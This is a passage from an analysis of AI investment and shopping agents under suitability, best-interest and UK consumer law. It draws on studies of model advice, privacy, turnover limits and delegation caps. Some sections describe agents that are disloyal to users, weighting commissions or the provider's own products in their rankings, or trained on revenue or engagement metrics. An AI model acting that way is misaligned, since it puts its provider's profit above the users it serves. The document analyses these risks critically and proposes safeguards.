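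For the share of the portfolio in equities, risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the predictive weight with GPT-4o, 69% with GPT-5.4 Nano, 55% with GPT-5.4 and 54% with GPT-5.4 Mini. (The paper's text gives a range of 57% to 88%, which doesn't match the lower figures in its appendix.) Ross and Lo also calculated an index by squaring each fact's share of the weight and adding the squares. The index equals 1 if a single fact has all the weight and 1/*k* if *k* facts have equal weight. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for equities, almost all of it from risk tolerance (0.882² is about 0.78).

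Risk tolerance ought to affect the split between shares and bonds, so giving it a heavy weight isn't wrong in itself, and Ross and Lo don't claim to know the right portfolio for any client. They object that income, time horizon and liquidity needs had so little additional effect on the recommendations. However, liquid assets had the most influence on how much cash GPT-5.4 recommended, and clients saving for education got tax-advantaged accounts.

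Requiring the models to search the web did not consistently reduce the weight they gave to risk tolerance. For equities, its share of the weight fell from 88% to 81% with GPT-4o but rose from 54% to 63% with GPT-5.4 Mini. Search also made the three GPT-5.4 models vary their portfolios less from client to client.

Newer models' advice still depends heavily on how the user answers a question about risk. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) described 100 real households to seven models eleven times each, once for every answer on a risk scale from 0 to 10. Depending on the model, the average recommended allocation to shares was 48 to 72 percentage points higher at 10 than at 0. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no shares for any household, whatever its age, wealth or time horizon.

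Age did make a difference at the other end of the scale, where the models recommended an average of 85% in shares for clients under 40 who answered 10 and 55% for those aged 60 and over. But each extra point on the scale raised the recommended percentage in shares by about as much for poorer households as for richer ones. A poor household that says it is very willing to take risks needs an adviser who also considers its finances.

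### Unstable answers and the value of asking

Relying on one answer about risk is a problem partly because people often answer differently when asked again. An American survey asked 3,712 people in 2007 and again in 2009 which of four statements best described the financial risk they would take, and 41% chose a different statement the second time. Some of these differences probably reflected real changes in attitude, since the 2008 crash came between the interviews. But in a smaller European study with a six-month gap and no crash, 36% of 171 people changed their answers by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 10.

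Bakshi and colleagues asked the seven models to advise 800 households from the American survey, first using each household's 2007 answer and then its 2009 answer, with every other fact unchanged. The recommended share of savings in stocks moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Among households whose answer had changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points. For the saver's $10,000, that would mean moving $2,400 to $3,500 into or out of stocks. Repeating an identical prompt moved the advice by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so the models' randomness explains little of the effect. The swings averaged 20 points for households under 40, twice the average for those aged 60 and over.

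Some movement is right, because the answer does contain information. A standard result from the statistics of testing gives a rough idea of how much. Let ρ be the answer's reliability, estimated from the correlation between the two interviews, and let *R*² be the share of variation in the answer that the household's other facts predict. An adviser should start from the attitude that those facts predict, then move towards the stated answer by this fraction of the gap:

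λ = (ρ − *R*²) / (1 − *R*²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33

By this standard, the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as they should have. The estimate assumes, among other things, that every change in the answer was noise. If the answer's reliability were as high as 0.8, the range would be only about 1.1 to 1.5 times. The measured swings don't depend on these assumptions.

Telling the models that the answer is unreliable reduced the swings for most of them, but it also moved recommendations towards an average portfolio. For people who had said they would take no financial risk, the recommended share of stocks rose from 4% to 22%. If their caution was real, the recommendation exposed them to more risk than they wanted, although that choice was theirs to make.

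Asking the client worked much better than adding a warning about unreliable answers. In a further test with 200 households, the researchers showed the models a previous answer and a new one that differed by a single level. When the models advised at once, they moved the recommended share by an average of 33.5 points. When the adviser first asked about the change and a scripted client replied that they had picked the wrong statement, this unwanted swing fell to 1.9 points. When the client said that the change was deliberate, the advice moved slightly more than it had without the question. The warning had removed about half of the unwanted swing, but also about half of the response to genuine changes.

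This is a best case, because the researchers supplied the question and the scripted replies were perfectly clear, whereas a real client might answer "I suppose so". The test doesn't show whether an agent would notice the inconsistency and ask about it unprompted. Still, it makes not asking hard to justify, since EU rules already expect firms to take steps to check that a client's information is consistent, and the whole test of 28,000 requests cost $59.88.

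### What a model assumes when told little

A model that has no facts about the user assumes some kind of typical investor. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) told GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B only to suppose that they were individual investors. Each model completed the broker Charles Schwab's seven-question risk questionnaire 100 times. The average risk score was 24.7 for GPT-4o, 20.0 for Gemini and 19.7 for Llama, which put GPT-4o in a more aggressive category than the other two. The models chose an investment period of five years or less in only 7 of the 300 runs.

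When the prompt gave no details about the investor, GPT-4o and Gemini answered much as if the investor had some experience. GPT-4o averaged 24.7 and Gemini 20.0, the same as when they were assigned the role of an investor with "some" experience. In the role of an investor with no experience, they scored 9.6 and 9.0. For an inexperienced saver of 62 who may need the money soon, the models' defaults for both experience and time horizon would err toward too much risk.

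The scores are dated, since newer models have replaced all three. The models were also playing an investor, which may differ from advising one. Even so, an agent needs a way to record that a fact is missing, so that it asks the user before applying a default. When the prompt did include details, the models responded to them. GPT-4o's average risk score fell from 29.9 for an investor in their twenties to 19.9 for one in their fifties, and from 29.6 for above-average wealth to 13.2 for below-average wealth.

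### How well human advisers tailor portfolios

Human advisers set a lower standard for tailoring advice to clients than the rules might suggest. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) studied more than 10,000 Canadian advisers and their 800,000 clients. Clients' recorded characteristics, including risk tolerance, age, income and financial knowledge, together explained only 12% of the variation in how much of their portfolios they held in shares. The adviser's identity alone explained 22%, and the adviser's identity and client characteristics together explained 30%.

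These advisers did respond to risk tolerance. Their least risk-tolerant clients held an average of 40% in risky assets and their most risk-tolerant 80%. But moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th changed a client's share of risky assets by 20 percentage points, and the best predictor of an adviser's recommendations was often the adviser's own portfolio. Clients paid 2.5% of their assets a year for this service, 1.5 percentage points more than for a fund that automatically adjusts its risk with the investor's age.

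Cautious clients may seek out cautious advisers, which would make tailoring look weaker than it is. To test this, Foerster and colleagues followed clients whose adviser had died, retired or resigned. These clients' portfolios became less like those of the old adviser's clients and more like those of the new adviser's clients, so much of the difference between portfolios came from the advisers.

These figures don't allow a direct ranking of people and models, because real portfolios reflect old purchases, taxes and clients who ignore advice, while the models filled in invented portfolios from scratch. The available evidence suggests that human advisers tailor too little and let their own tastes shape their advice, while models respond strongly to the client, but mostly to one of the client's answers. Bakshi and colleagues cite work by Rumpf and colleagues in which a model responded about three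 times as strongly to stated risk tolerance as human advisers did.

The Canadian advisers had about 80 clients each, so one adviser's odd preferences affected about 80 households, while a model's default assumptions could affect millions. But a provider can measure and correct a fault in one model much more easily than a regulator can retrain 10,000 advisers.

### The privacy cost of a better-informed agent

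Almost all the information that would help an agent serve its user would also do harm if the wrong people obtained it. An agent with access to a user's salary, debts and family news could reveal them to a merchant during a negotiation or lose them in a breach. Gorelov warns that banks could also face data protection liabilities if agents share data improperly.

*Autonomy Matters* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how 450 Americans react to this risk. Each participant named three facts that an agent could share and three that they wanted to keep private. The agent then spoke for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. The experiment varied which facts the agent had (all six, only the three shareable ones, or none) and when it needed approval to send a message (always, never, or only when a detector flagged something sensitive).

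When every message required approval, participants whose agent had no personal facts rated their privacy concern 2.1 points lower on a seven-point scale than those whose agent had all six. Participants whose agent had only the shareable facts were 1.4 points less concerned and 1.1 points more willing to use the agent than those whose agent had all six. People seem to accept an agent that has personal facts if those facts are shareable.

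When the agent stopped only for sensitive messages, the difference in concern between an agent with all six facts and one with none shrank from 2.1 points to about 0.2. This result describes a safeguard that worked at least once, because the researchers replaced 11 participants who had received no correct warning although the detector had missed something sensitive. Lower concern also doesn't necessarily mean less exposure. Across all three autonomy levels, every participant whose agent had all six facts saw it include at least one private fact in a message, and 37% of them didn't notice anything sensitive, even though they had named these facts as private only minutes earlier.

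The experiment weakens the idea that users can protect themselves by watching what an agent shares. However, it involved a chat about travel plans, not a brokerage account, and people may guard their finances more carefully than a bad habit at work. Withholding facts that the agent doesn't need is safer. Suitability law allows this, since the EU rules tie the information a firm must collect to the service it provides. An agent that buys a washing machine needs a budget and the width of the space for the machine, but not the owner's pension statement.

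An investment agent that can't see the user's bank account must rely on the user's answers, which are unstable, and may not notice when the user's salary stops. A reasonable compromise is to ask about purposes and plans, and to connect accounts mainly for facts that change without warning. Even then, the agent's access can be limited, since an alert that a salary payment is missing reveals much less than the full bank statement.

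The agent could learn most of what it still needs to know about the saver without reading their email. It could ask when they plan to retire, what the other $50,000 is for, how much of the $10,000 they could lose without changing those plans, and whether "nothing crazy" rules out a fund that might fall by a third in a year.

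## Suitability of the trades and of the delegation

Suppose the agent has asked its questions and learned that the saver plans to retire in three years, that the roof will take $45,000 of the other $50,000, and that "nothing crazy" rules out anything that could fall by a third. The suitability duty requires the agent's investments to fit those answers. A separate question is whether it suits this saver to let software make the decisions at all, and if so, with how much freedom.

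### The three parts of suitability

FINRA's Rule 2111 divides suitability into three obligations:

- **Reasonable basis:** the broker must have grounds, after proper research, to believe that a recommendation suits at least some investors.
- **Customer-specific:** the broker must have grounds to believe that it suits this customer.
- **Quantitative:** the broker must have grounds to believe that a series of recommended trades isn't excessive for the customer, even if each trade would be suitable alone.

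Regulation Best Interest has replaced FINRA's suitability rule for retail customers but keeps all three parts, so the rule is still a good guide to what brokers owe them. When FINRA amended the rule, it noted that any broker that meets the best-interest standard also meets the suitability standard. The rule still governs recommendations to other clients, such as companies, according to Burr & Forman's *FINRA Amends Rules to Comply with Reg. BI*.

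For an agent, the reasonable-basis question is whether it suits anyone at all. An agent that duplicates one order in every thirty probably doesn't. Otherwise the test is easy to pass, since even an agent that speculates in same-day options might suit a hobbyist with $200 to lose. It is harder for the broker to meet the requirement that it understand the risks and rewards of what it recommends, and failing to do so is itself a violation. Debevoise warns that a firm will struggle to defend a recommendation if it can't explain why its AI tool chose a security and what the alternatives were.

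Users can't easily run this test themselves. If an agent gets 1% of its actions wrong, a user who watches 20 actions has an 82% chance of seeing no errors (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). Even at a 5% error rate, the chance is 36%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 independent actions without an error, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A provider can run 300 actions on simulated accounts before launch, whereas a user would have to run them with real money.

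The customer-specific part requires the agent's choices to fit the individual customer. Debevoise expects that a broker relying on the output of a generic prompt would fail this requirement, because nothing in the prompt reflects the customer's needs. Rule 2111 lets brokers skip this part for an institution that can evaluate risks independently and says that it is doing so. If the institution has handed its decisions to an adviser, the broker looks at the adviser's ability instead. Retail customers have no such exemption, so a broker can't treat the saver as a professional just because the saver's agent knows a lot about bonds.

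The quantitative part used to apply only to brokers who controlled the customer's account, either formally or because the customer routinely followed advice that they couldn't evaluate. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 18-13* (2018) proposed dropping this condition, partly because it forced customers to admit that they lacked sophistication, and FINRA dropped it in 2020. The change helps users who approve an agent's trades one by one. Under the old test, a broker offering the agent could have argued that a user who approved forty trades a week was in control. FINRA now has to prove only that the broker recommended the trades and that there were too many for the customer. Unlike in a case of churning, the fraudulent form of excessive trading, it doesn't have to prove intent, which would be hard when software chose the trades.

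### Appropriateness and target markets

European and British law has two narrower requirements that are easy to confuse with suitability. The appropriateness test applies when a customer chooses a complex product without advice, and it covers only the customer's knowledge and experience. Target-market rules require the makers of investment products to decide which customers each product is for, and sellers to take that into account.

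| Test | Who applies it | What it considers | If the product fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitability | An adviser or portfolio manager | One customer's finances, aims, risk tolerance, knowledge and experience | The firm must not recommend it or buy it for the customer |
| Appropriateness | The firm taking the order | One customer's knowledge and experience | The firm warns the customer, who may still be able to buy |
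| Target market | The product's maker and its sellers | The needs of a group of customers | The firms should not normally aim the product at that group |

A retired options trader could pass an appropriateness test for options even if he needs the money to pay for a roof next month. The test also covers knowledge of the product, and someone who understands options may know little about agents. An appropriateness test for agents could check whether the user knows that the agent may misread an instruction and will keep trading overnight, and whether the user knows how to stop it. This test would be cheap to run and would require no financial data, but a user who failed could often click past the warning.

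Target-market rules cover investment products, so they don't directly apply to an agent that buys them. Britain's Consumer Duty takes a similar approach to services. Mills describes it as requiring authorised firms to design products and services that meet their customers' needs. A company that advertises an agent as needing no technical experience has in effect named a target market, and it ought to test the agent with people who lack that experience. But even an agent designed for cautious savers near retirement could be wrong for a saver who will soon need the money to repair a roof.

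### When the trades fit and the delegation does not

A delegation consists of the accounts, products and sums that a user entrusts to an agent, and the time the agent may act without review. It is suitable if the user can afford the possible losses and can supervise the agent well enough to limit them. Either the trades or the delegation can be suitable when the other isn't.

A delegation can be unsuitable even when every trade is suitable. For example, an agent manages $80,000 for a 74-year-old widower with early memory loss. It buys low-cost funds of short-term government bonds, which fit his needs, and every trade would pass a suitability review. But the agent also has permission to trade options and transfer cash, and he wouldn't notice if it did either. Even if two years pass without a loss, the delegation is unsuitable throughout because of the risk it exposes him to, just as a reckless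 portfolio is unsuitable even in a rising market.

This case is hard because he may be worse off without an agent, since he might forget to reinvest the money or trust a fraudulent caller who offers to do it. A better solution is to limit the agent to bond funds and cash, block transfers out of the account, and send a monthly statement to a relative he trusts.

Suppose a 41-year-old accountant puts $8,000 in a separate account for her agent to trade. The agent can't withdraw money and must ask before each trade, and she reads every request, so the delegation suits her well. She has told the agent that the money is for a tax bill due in January, but in November it proposes buying semiconductor shares and she approves. The trade is unsuitable because the shares might not recover from a fall before the bill is due.

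She understood the risk and agreed to it, but the agent proposed the shares, and a customer's consent doesn't make an unsuitable recommendation suitable. The decision would have been hers if the shares had been her own idea. In proposing Regulation Best Interest, the SEC took the view that a customer's knowledge of markets, or some control over the account, should not relieve a broker of responsibility for its recommendations. The same should apply to a provider that owes an adviser's duties.

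American law comes closest to a suitability test for delegation in its treatment of account types. The SEC's *Standards of Conduct for Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers* (2022), a staff bulletin without legal force of its own, covers recommendations to open a brokerage account, where customers typically make the decisions, or an advisory account, where a professional may manage the money. SEC staff expect firms to consider the customer's financial sophistication, wish to make their own decisions and need for monitoring. A customer's preference alone doesn't justify a recommendation, because the customer may not understand the difference between the accounts. But the firm doesn't have to refuse a customer who insists on an account it advised against.

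The SEC's interpretation in the Federal Register (2019) also applies an adviser's fiduciary duty to advice about engaging a sub-adviser, another firm that manages some of the client's money. Letting an agent trade resembles both hiring a sub-adviser and changing the type of account. By analogy, a firm that urged the saver to stop approving trades and only observe them would need to consider whether the saver could still supervise the agent.

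According to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest*, when a customer acts on one firm's recommendation at another firm, the regulation covers the second firm only if it also made a recommendation.

### Turnover and costs

Suppose the saver's agent keeps about $10,000 invested all year, buys $120,000 of shares in total and incurs costs equal to 0.3% of its purchases. FINRA looks mainly at two measures of excessive trading. Turnover is roughly the number of times a year the agent replaces the whole account. The cost-to-equity ratio is the return the account must earn to cover its costs.

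Turnover = $120,000 / $10,000 = 12

Cost-to-equity ratio = (0.003 × $120,000) / $10,000 = $360 / $10,000 = 3.6%

According to FINRA, a turnover of 6 or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20% generally indicates excessive trading. The saver's agent has twice that turnover, but its cost-to-equity ratio is below 4%.

Turnover and the cost-to-equity ratio disagree because trading has become cheap. If the account's equity equals its average investment, the cost-to-equity ratio is turnover multiplied by the cost of each dollar of purchases. A turnover of 6 gives a ratio of 20% only if that cost is about 3.3 cents. Courts already treated a turnover of 6 as excessive in 1980, when commissions were much higher than now. At 0.3 cents per dollar, the agent would need a turnover of 67 to reach 20%, replacing the whole account every five or six days.

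Ascensus' *FINRA Issues First Reg BI Enforcement Action* describes the kind of case these measures were designed to catch. A broker recommended more than 350 trades to a 63-year-old whose account averaged less than $30,000. The trades cost the customer more than $54,000, or roughly $150 each, for an annualised cost-to-equity ratio above 158%. An agent could make as many trades today for a small fraction of that cost.

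High turnover can be harmless. An agent that puts $10,000 into one-month Treasury bills and replaces them every month also has a turnover of 12, and few portfolios are safer. A cost ratio of 3.6% is low by the standards of churning, but it is more than the 2.5% a year that the Canadian clients studied by Foerster and colleagues paid for human advice. If the saver's shares returned 5% a year before costs, $10,000 would grow in ten years to about $16,300 without the trading costs and about $11,500 with them.

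The cost ratio can also leave out some expenses. Even if a broker charges no commission, the customer loses a little on each trade through the spread, the gap between the buying and selling price. The definition in the Washington Administrative Code's *WAC 460-20C-170* covers both commissions and costs, so a firm can't assume that commission-free trading has a ratio of zero. Frequent trading may also raise the customer's taxes, because the United States generally taxes gains on shares held for a year or less at higher rates.

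FINRA's warning levels vary with the customer. In one case, the SEC found a turnover of 3.21 and a cost-to-equity ratio of 8.7% excessive for conservative investors. In another, a disciplinary committee accepted a turnover of 9.6 because the customers had highly speculative aims and could withstand the losses. A saver who asked for "nothing crazy" belongs with the conservative investors. The agent's provider should have to explain a turnover of 12 unless the agent is rolling over something like Treasury bills.

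Brokers who churn accounts usually do it for commissions. A provider that charges a flat subscription lacks that motive, but its agent may still trade too much. Feng, Li and Liu (2025), in *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation*, warn that a system that adapts too readily can mistake noise for a signal and trade excessively. It might sell shares after a temporary fall and miss the recovery. FINRA considers repeated selling and reinvesting over short periods a hallmark of excessive trading, and says this pattern can prove a violation by itself. The pattern is more useful than the cost ratio for detecting excessive trading by agents, because it doesn't depend on the price of a trade.

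### What can go wrong between checks

The risk of a delegation depends largely on how much the agent can do before the user reviews its actions. If it takes 20 actions of $200 each without review, 1% of its actions are wrong, and each error irreversibly loses the full amount, the expected loss is $40. Losing the full amount is more realistic for payments than for shares, which rarely lose all their value.

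Expected loss = 20 × $200 × 0.01 = $40

Worst case = 20 × $200 = $4,000

An expected loss of $40 may be a fair price for the time saved. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 18%, and the chance that all 20 actions go wrong is practically zero. But an agent's errors can share a cause. If it misreads the instruction or picks the wrong payee at the start, it may repeat the mistake 20 times. A 1% chance of that gives the same expected loss, but the saver could lose $4,000, which is 27% of the $15,000 left after paying for the roof. A suitability test for delegation therefore has to compare the worst case with the user's capacity for loss.

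There are two main ways to reduce the worst case. One is to cap how much the agent can spend before the user reviews its work. With a cap of $1,000, it must stop after five actions of $200. The other is to lower the agent's autonomy level so that it must stop for the user after every fifth action, whatever it has spent. Both limits give the same result here, because the worst case is the number of unreviewed actions multiplied by the size of each. A user who can afford to lose $1,000 could allow 20 unreviewed actions of $50, five of $200 or one of $1,000.

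A cap and a lower autonomy level can therefore partly substitute for each other. Suppose the agent has no cap but must ask before each of its 20 actions. If the user catches three errors in four, the expected loss falls from $40 to $10, but if the user approves everything without reading it, the worst case is still $4,000. A cap limits losses even when the user isn't paying attention, so it is the better protection for the widower, while the accountant can rely more on approvals.

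Caps also block good purchases. An agent with a limit of $200 per purchase can't buy a $700 washing machine, however good the price. One solution is to let it act alone up to $200 and ask the user above that. Reversibility also limits losses. If the user could get three-quarters of the money back, the worst case would fall from $4,000 to $1,000. Mills expects retail finance to follow similar logic, with more automation for routine actions that are easy to reverse and stronger controls for those that are valuable or important to the customer.

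### When to check again

Under Regulation Best Interest, a broker generally has no duty to monitor an investment after recommending it. An adviser's fiduciary duty, by contrast, applies to the entire relationship, as the SEC's *IABD Staff Bulletin on Duty of Care* explains.

How often an adviser must monitor a client's investments depends on what the client has hired it to do. According to the SEC's interpretation in the Federal Register, an adviser with an ongoing relationship and a regular fee based on the client's assets has relatively extensive monitoring duties. One that writes a single financial plan for a one-time fee probably has none. The adviser and client can agree on a schedule, such as quarterly reviews, if the adviser discloses it fully and the client gives informed consent. The SEC says that an adviser that put a retail client in leveraged funds designed for short-term trading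 would need to monitor them daily.

By this logic, if the provider of a subscription agent with continuing discretion counts as an adviser, it would have extensive monitoring duties. These would cover the delegation as well as the portfolio, because the SEC expects advisers in ongoing relationships to consider whether a client's account type is still in the client's best interest.

A broker can also take on a continuing duty by agreeing to monitor an account. Rule 2111 treats explicit advice to hold a security as a recommendation. In 2019 the SEC went further, saying that a broker that has agreed to monitor an account implicitly recommends holding if it reviews the account and says nothing. A broker's AI agent that checks a portfolio every trading day and reports "no changes needed" may be making about 250 recommendations a year.

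The SEC's interpretation also lists events that could oblige an adviser to make new inquiries, including the client's retirement, a change in their marital status and a change in tax law. Such events should also prompt a review of an agent's authority. After retirement, the saver no longer has a salary to make up for losses, so the $4,000 worst-case loss may need to be lower. A serious illness might leave the user unable to check the agent, even if the investments are still suitable. The agent could then pause new purchases until the user confirms its instructions, but it should keep paying bills such as insurance, because a missed payment can do more harm than a bad trade.

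Model updates have no exact equivalent in these rules. The nearest comparison is a change of human adviser. When the Canadian clients changed advisers, their portfolios came to resemble those of the new adviser's other clients. A model update could have a similar effect on every user's portfolio at once. Performance can also deteriorate without an update as products and customers change, which Mills calls model drift. He argues that one-off testing isn't enough for higher-risk uses, and that models that keep learning after release are harder to test and audit.

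Before each release, a provider could run the old and new models on the same invented customers and repeat its 300 test actions. If the new model would move the saver from bonds into shares, the agent should ask first, even if the original instruction was broad enough to allow the change. Mills says that each action must fall within a "valid, live and properly scoped delegation of authority". A minor software fix wouldn't require new consent, but a different investment strategy probably would.

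### Suitability and continuous action

Critics can object that suitability was designed for single recommendations, whereas an agent may make a thousand small decisions a week and will have made many more by the time anyone judges one of them. Mills warns that one-off consent may not be enough when an agent keeps acting autonomously, and that users may be harmed before they realize it. Debevoise says people may be unable to review an AI system's recommendation before the opportunity to profit from it has passed.

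The history of the rules doesn't support the first part of this objection. Rule 2111 covers investment strategies and continuing purchases as well as single trades. Regulation Best Interest, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires a series of recommended transactions to be in the customer's best interest when taken together. Human portfolio managers have traded at their own discretion for decades. They work within a mandate, an agreed description of what they may do, and a supervisor can compare their trades with it.

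Software can enforce a mandate more strictly than a supervisor can. It can block trades in barred products and stop trading when losses or turnover reach a limit. If the saver's agent had a turnover limit of 6 and bought $10,000 of shares every month, it would have to stop trading at the end of June.

Speed is a more serious problem. An agent could lose the saver's money in an afternoon, well before a quarterly review, so the limits have to apply before each order goes out. Feng and colleagues suggest circuit breakers that slow a system's changes to a portfolio during market turbulence. These need careful design, because a breaker that blocks all trades could trap the saver in a falling investment.

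Suitability also can't deal with harm that appears only across many accounts. If 100,000 users' agents each put $500 into the same small company, every purchase might be suitable for the user, but together they amount to $50 million, enough to push up the share price and leave the last buyers with losses when the agents sell. Debevoise suggests that firms watch for sudden increases in purchases of small technology companies across many client accounts. But if the users are spread across a dozen brokers, the agent provider may be the only company that can see the pattern.

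## Best interest and loyalty

Many investments can pass a suitability test for the same person. For a saver who has ruled out anything that could fall by a third, dozens of short-term bond funds may be suitable, but they differ in what they cost and who profits from them. Rules on best interest and loyalty limit how much a firm's own profit may influence which fund it picks.

### Three standards and one bond fund

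American brokers that make recommendations must follow Regulation Best Interest, which has four component obligations. A broker can satisfy the general duty to act in the customer's best interest only by meeting all four, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 23-20*.

- **Disclosure:** the broker must give the customer the material facts in writing, including fees and conflicts, before or at the time of the recommendation.
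- **Care:** the broker must use reasonable diligence and skill, weigh costs and reasonably available alternatives, and not put its own interest first.
- **Conflicts of interest:** the broker must identify its conflicts and at least disclose them. It must go further with some of them, for example by abolishing sales contests for particular securities.
- **Compliance:** the broker must have written policies designed to achieve all this.

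The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) is the main official account of an investment adviser's fiduciary duty of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires advice in the client's best interest, judged by the client's own objectives. According to ThinkAdvisor's *The SEC Investment Adviser Standard of Conduct* (2019), the duty of loyalty requires the adviser to either eliminate a conflict or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. An adviser can't rely on that consent if it should know that the client did not understand the conflict. According to Akin Gump's *SEC Adopts New Interpretation of Fiduciary Duty*, if a conflict is too complicated to explain to a retail client, the adviser should eliminate it or reduce it until it can be explained.

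Britain's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires authorised firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Under its three cross-cutting rules, firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives. The duty doesn't make firms fiduciaries, and they may still seek a profit. But the duty applies to the design and price of a service whether or not anyone gave advice.

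Suppose the saver's agent offers only its provider's own funds. It puts the $10,000 into a government bond fund that charges 0.4% a year, although a rival's fund with similar bonds charges 0.1%. The saver pays $40 a year in fees instead of $10.

| Question | Regulation Best Interest | Adviser's fiduciary duty | Consumer Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | When a broker recommends the fund | Throughout the relationship | Throughout the design, sale and support of the service |
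| What must the firm do about its narrow menu? | Disclose it and prevent it from putting the firm's interest first | Disclose it well enough for the saver to consent | Design the service in good faith for its target customers |
| Can the firm charge the extra $30? | Only with a good reason to think the fund is in this saver's best interest | The same, and the saver must consent to the conflict | Only if the price is reasonable for what customers get |
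| What happens after the purchase? | Usually nothing more | The firm monitors the investment as far as its role requires | The firm monitors customers' outcomes and acts on poor ones |

SEC staff say that the two American standards, one for brokers and one for advisers, generally produce substantially similar results, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *SIFMA Evolving Standards of Care Outline* (2024). A client's consent doesn't excuse an adviser from giving advice in the client's best interest, and a broker can't defend recommending a poor fund on the grounds that its menu contained nothing better. The British duty differs more, because a firm has to look at the results for whole groups of customers. If a million savers each overpaid by $30, an American broker or adviser would have to justify each recommendation separately, while a British firm would have to justify the $30 million total.

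Staff guidance on conflicts suits software fairly well. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* defines a conflict as an interest that might incline a firm, consciously or unconsciously, towards advice that isn't disinterested. A ranking system trained on past sales might favour an expensive fund without any engineer intending it, and an investigator wouldn't need to prove intent.

Regulation Best Interest's duty to mitigate conflicts fits AI agents less well, because it covers incentives for a "natural person" working for the broker, such as a bonus for selling the firm's own funds. Software earns no bonus, so a broker that replaces its salespeople with an agent removes the incentive the duty covers, even if the agent's ranking favours the same funds. The broker still has to disclose the conflict and meet the care obligation, but the mitigation duty no longer specifically requires it to reduce the bias.

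Disclosure is also hard to time. *Preparing for Reg BI Exams* (ThinkAdvisor, 2020) explains that written disclosure must come no later than the recommendation. This makes sense when a customer is about to make a decision, but a saver who only observes an agent decides nothing when it trades. The provider could disclose everything at sign-up, though the saver may have forgotten it by the time the agent buys the fund in October.

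### Conflicts of interest in agents

Paid placement is the simplest way for a provider to profit from an agent's choices. A shop or fund manager pays the provider whenever the agent picks its product. Let *V* be a product's value to the user minus its price, *C* the provider's commission, and *w* the commission's weight in the agent's ranking.

Score = *V* + *w* × *C*

Suppose one washing machine is worth $90 more to the user than it costs and pays no commission, while another is worth $75 more than it costs and pays $40. If *w* is 0.5, the first scores 90 and the second scores 75 + 20 = 95, so the agent buys the second and the user is $15 worse off. The loss can't exceed *w* times the difference in commission, which is $20 here, because a machine that was worse by more than that would not have scored highest. Few users would notice a $15 loss, but a million such purchases would cost them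 $15 million in total. Loyalty requires *w* to be zero, so that commissions don't affect the agent's choice.

A provider can also steer users to its own services. The profit on its own fund, payment card or shop then replaces *C*, and no outside payment appears in its accounts to alert an auditor. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets* identifies such self-preference by dominant platforms as an urgent risk under British competition law. Users may find it hard to leave even after noticing the steering, because a new agent wouldn't have the old one's record of their preferences.

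Revenue can also rise with activity. Many brokers that charge no commission receive a payment for each order from the trading firm that fills it, so an agent with a turnover of 12 earns its broker more than one with a turnover of 1. A provider that charges by usage earns more when an agent checks prices every hour, even if once a week would be enough. Brokers and providers therefore both have a reason to prefer agents that act without asking.

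Developers can build a similar bias into a model through training. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of measure that developers might use to improve an assistant. Signals of real benefit to users create no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute, and relying on them is at first a failure of competence. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows the ratings are misleading but keeps using them because a correction would reduce engagement. Measures of retention or revenue create a conflict from the start. For an investment agent, the three might be the user's progress towards a goal, the user's approval of each trade, and the number of trades.

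Personalisation makes these conflicts harder to see. If everyone got the same ranking, a journalist could repeat a search and find a sponsored product at the top. When each ranking depends on the user's history, a bad choice looks like a response to that person's tastes. A system optimised for revenue could even give commissions more weight for users who never compare prices, without anyone programming it to. A provider can test whether commissions affect the choices by running the same requests twice, with commissions set to zero the second time. Outsiders need the provider's help to run this test, because only the provider can change the commissions in its ranking.

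### Britain's consumer law approach

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer and competition law, warns in *Agentic AI and consumers* (March 2026) that an agent may not be a "faithful servant". Users might end up with products that are more profitable for the business but suit them less, and detailed personalisation could make the steering harder to notice. The CMA also warns that people who delegate for a long time may become worse at spotting when an agent makes errors or departs from their preferences.

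One of its illustrations is an agent that manages a person's shopping, subscriptions and everyday finances. The risks include hidden incentives, biased recommendations and searches that cover less of the market than the user believes. The safeguards include training the agent to disclose incentives and affiliations, requiring confirmation for high-risk actions, keeping strong audit logs, and settling who is liable if the agent goes beyond its instructions. In March the CMA described consumer agents as still being narrow tools that mostly asked for confirmation. Six months later Meta and OpenAI were selling agents much closer to the one in the illustration.

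The CMA's guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), makes a business responsible for its agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. Breaking consumer law can cost a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In one example, a deal comparison service's agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest match. The service should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers.

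The washing machine agent's provider would breach these requirements if it hid the commission. The requirements would protect the saver less in the bond fund case. A provider that clearly told the saver "we search only our own funds" would probably comply, because consumer law stops businesses from misleading or pressuring customers but doesn't oblige them to find the best product. A loyal adviser would have to do more than disclose that limit.

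British regulators have since tried to coordinate their approach to personal agents through DRCF, a forum of the CMA, the FCA and the regulators for data protection and communications. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on 30 October, explains how existing law applies to these agents. On 16 November, DRCF (2026) also published a joint letter to ministers setting out what its members expect of firms that launch them. Albu reports the FCA's position that an authorised financial firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI system whether they built it or bought it, and that they must understand how much autonomy it has.

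### The SEC's abandoned rule on predictive analytics

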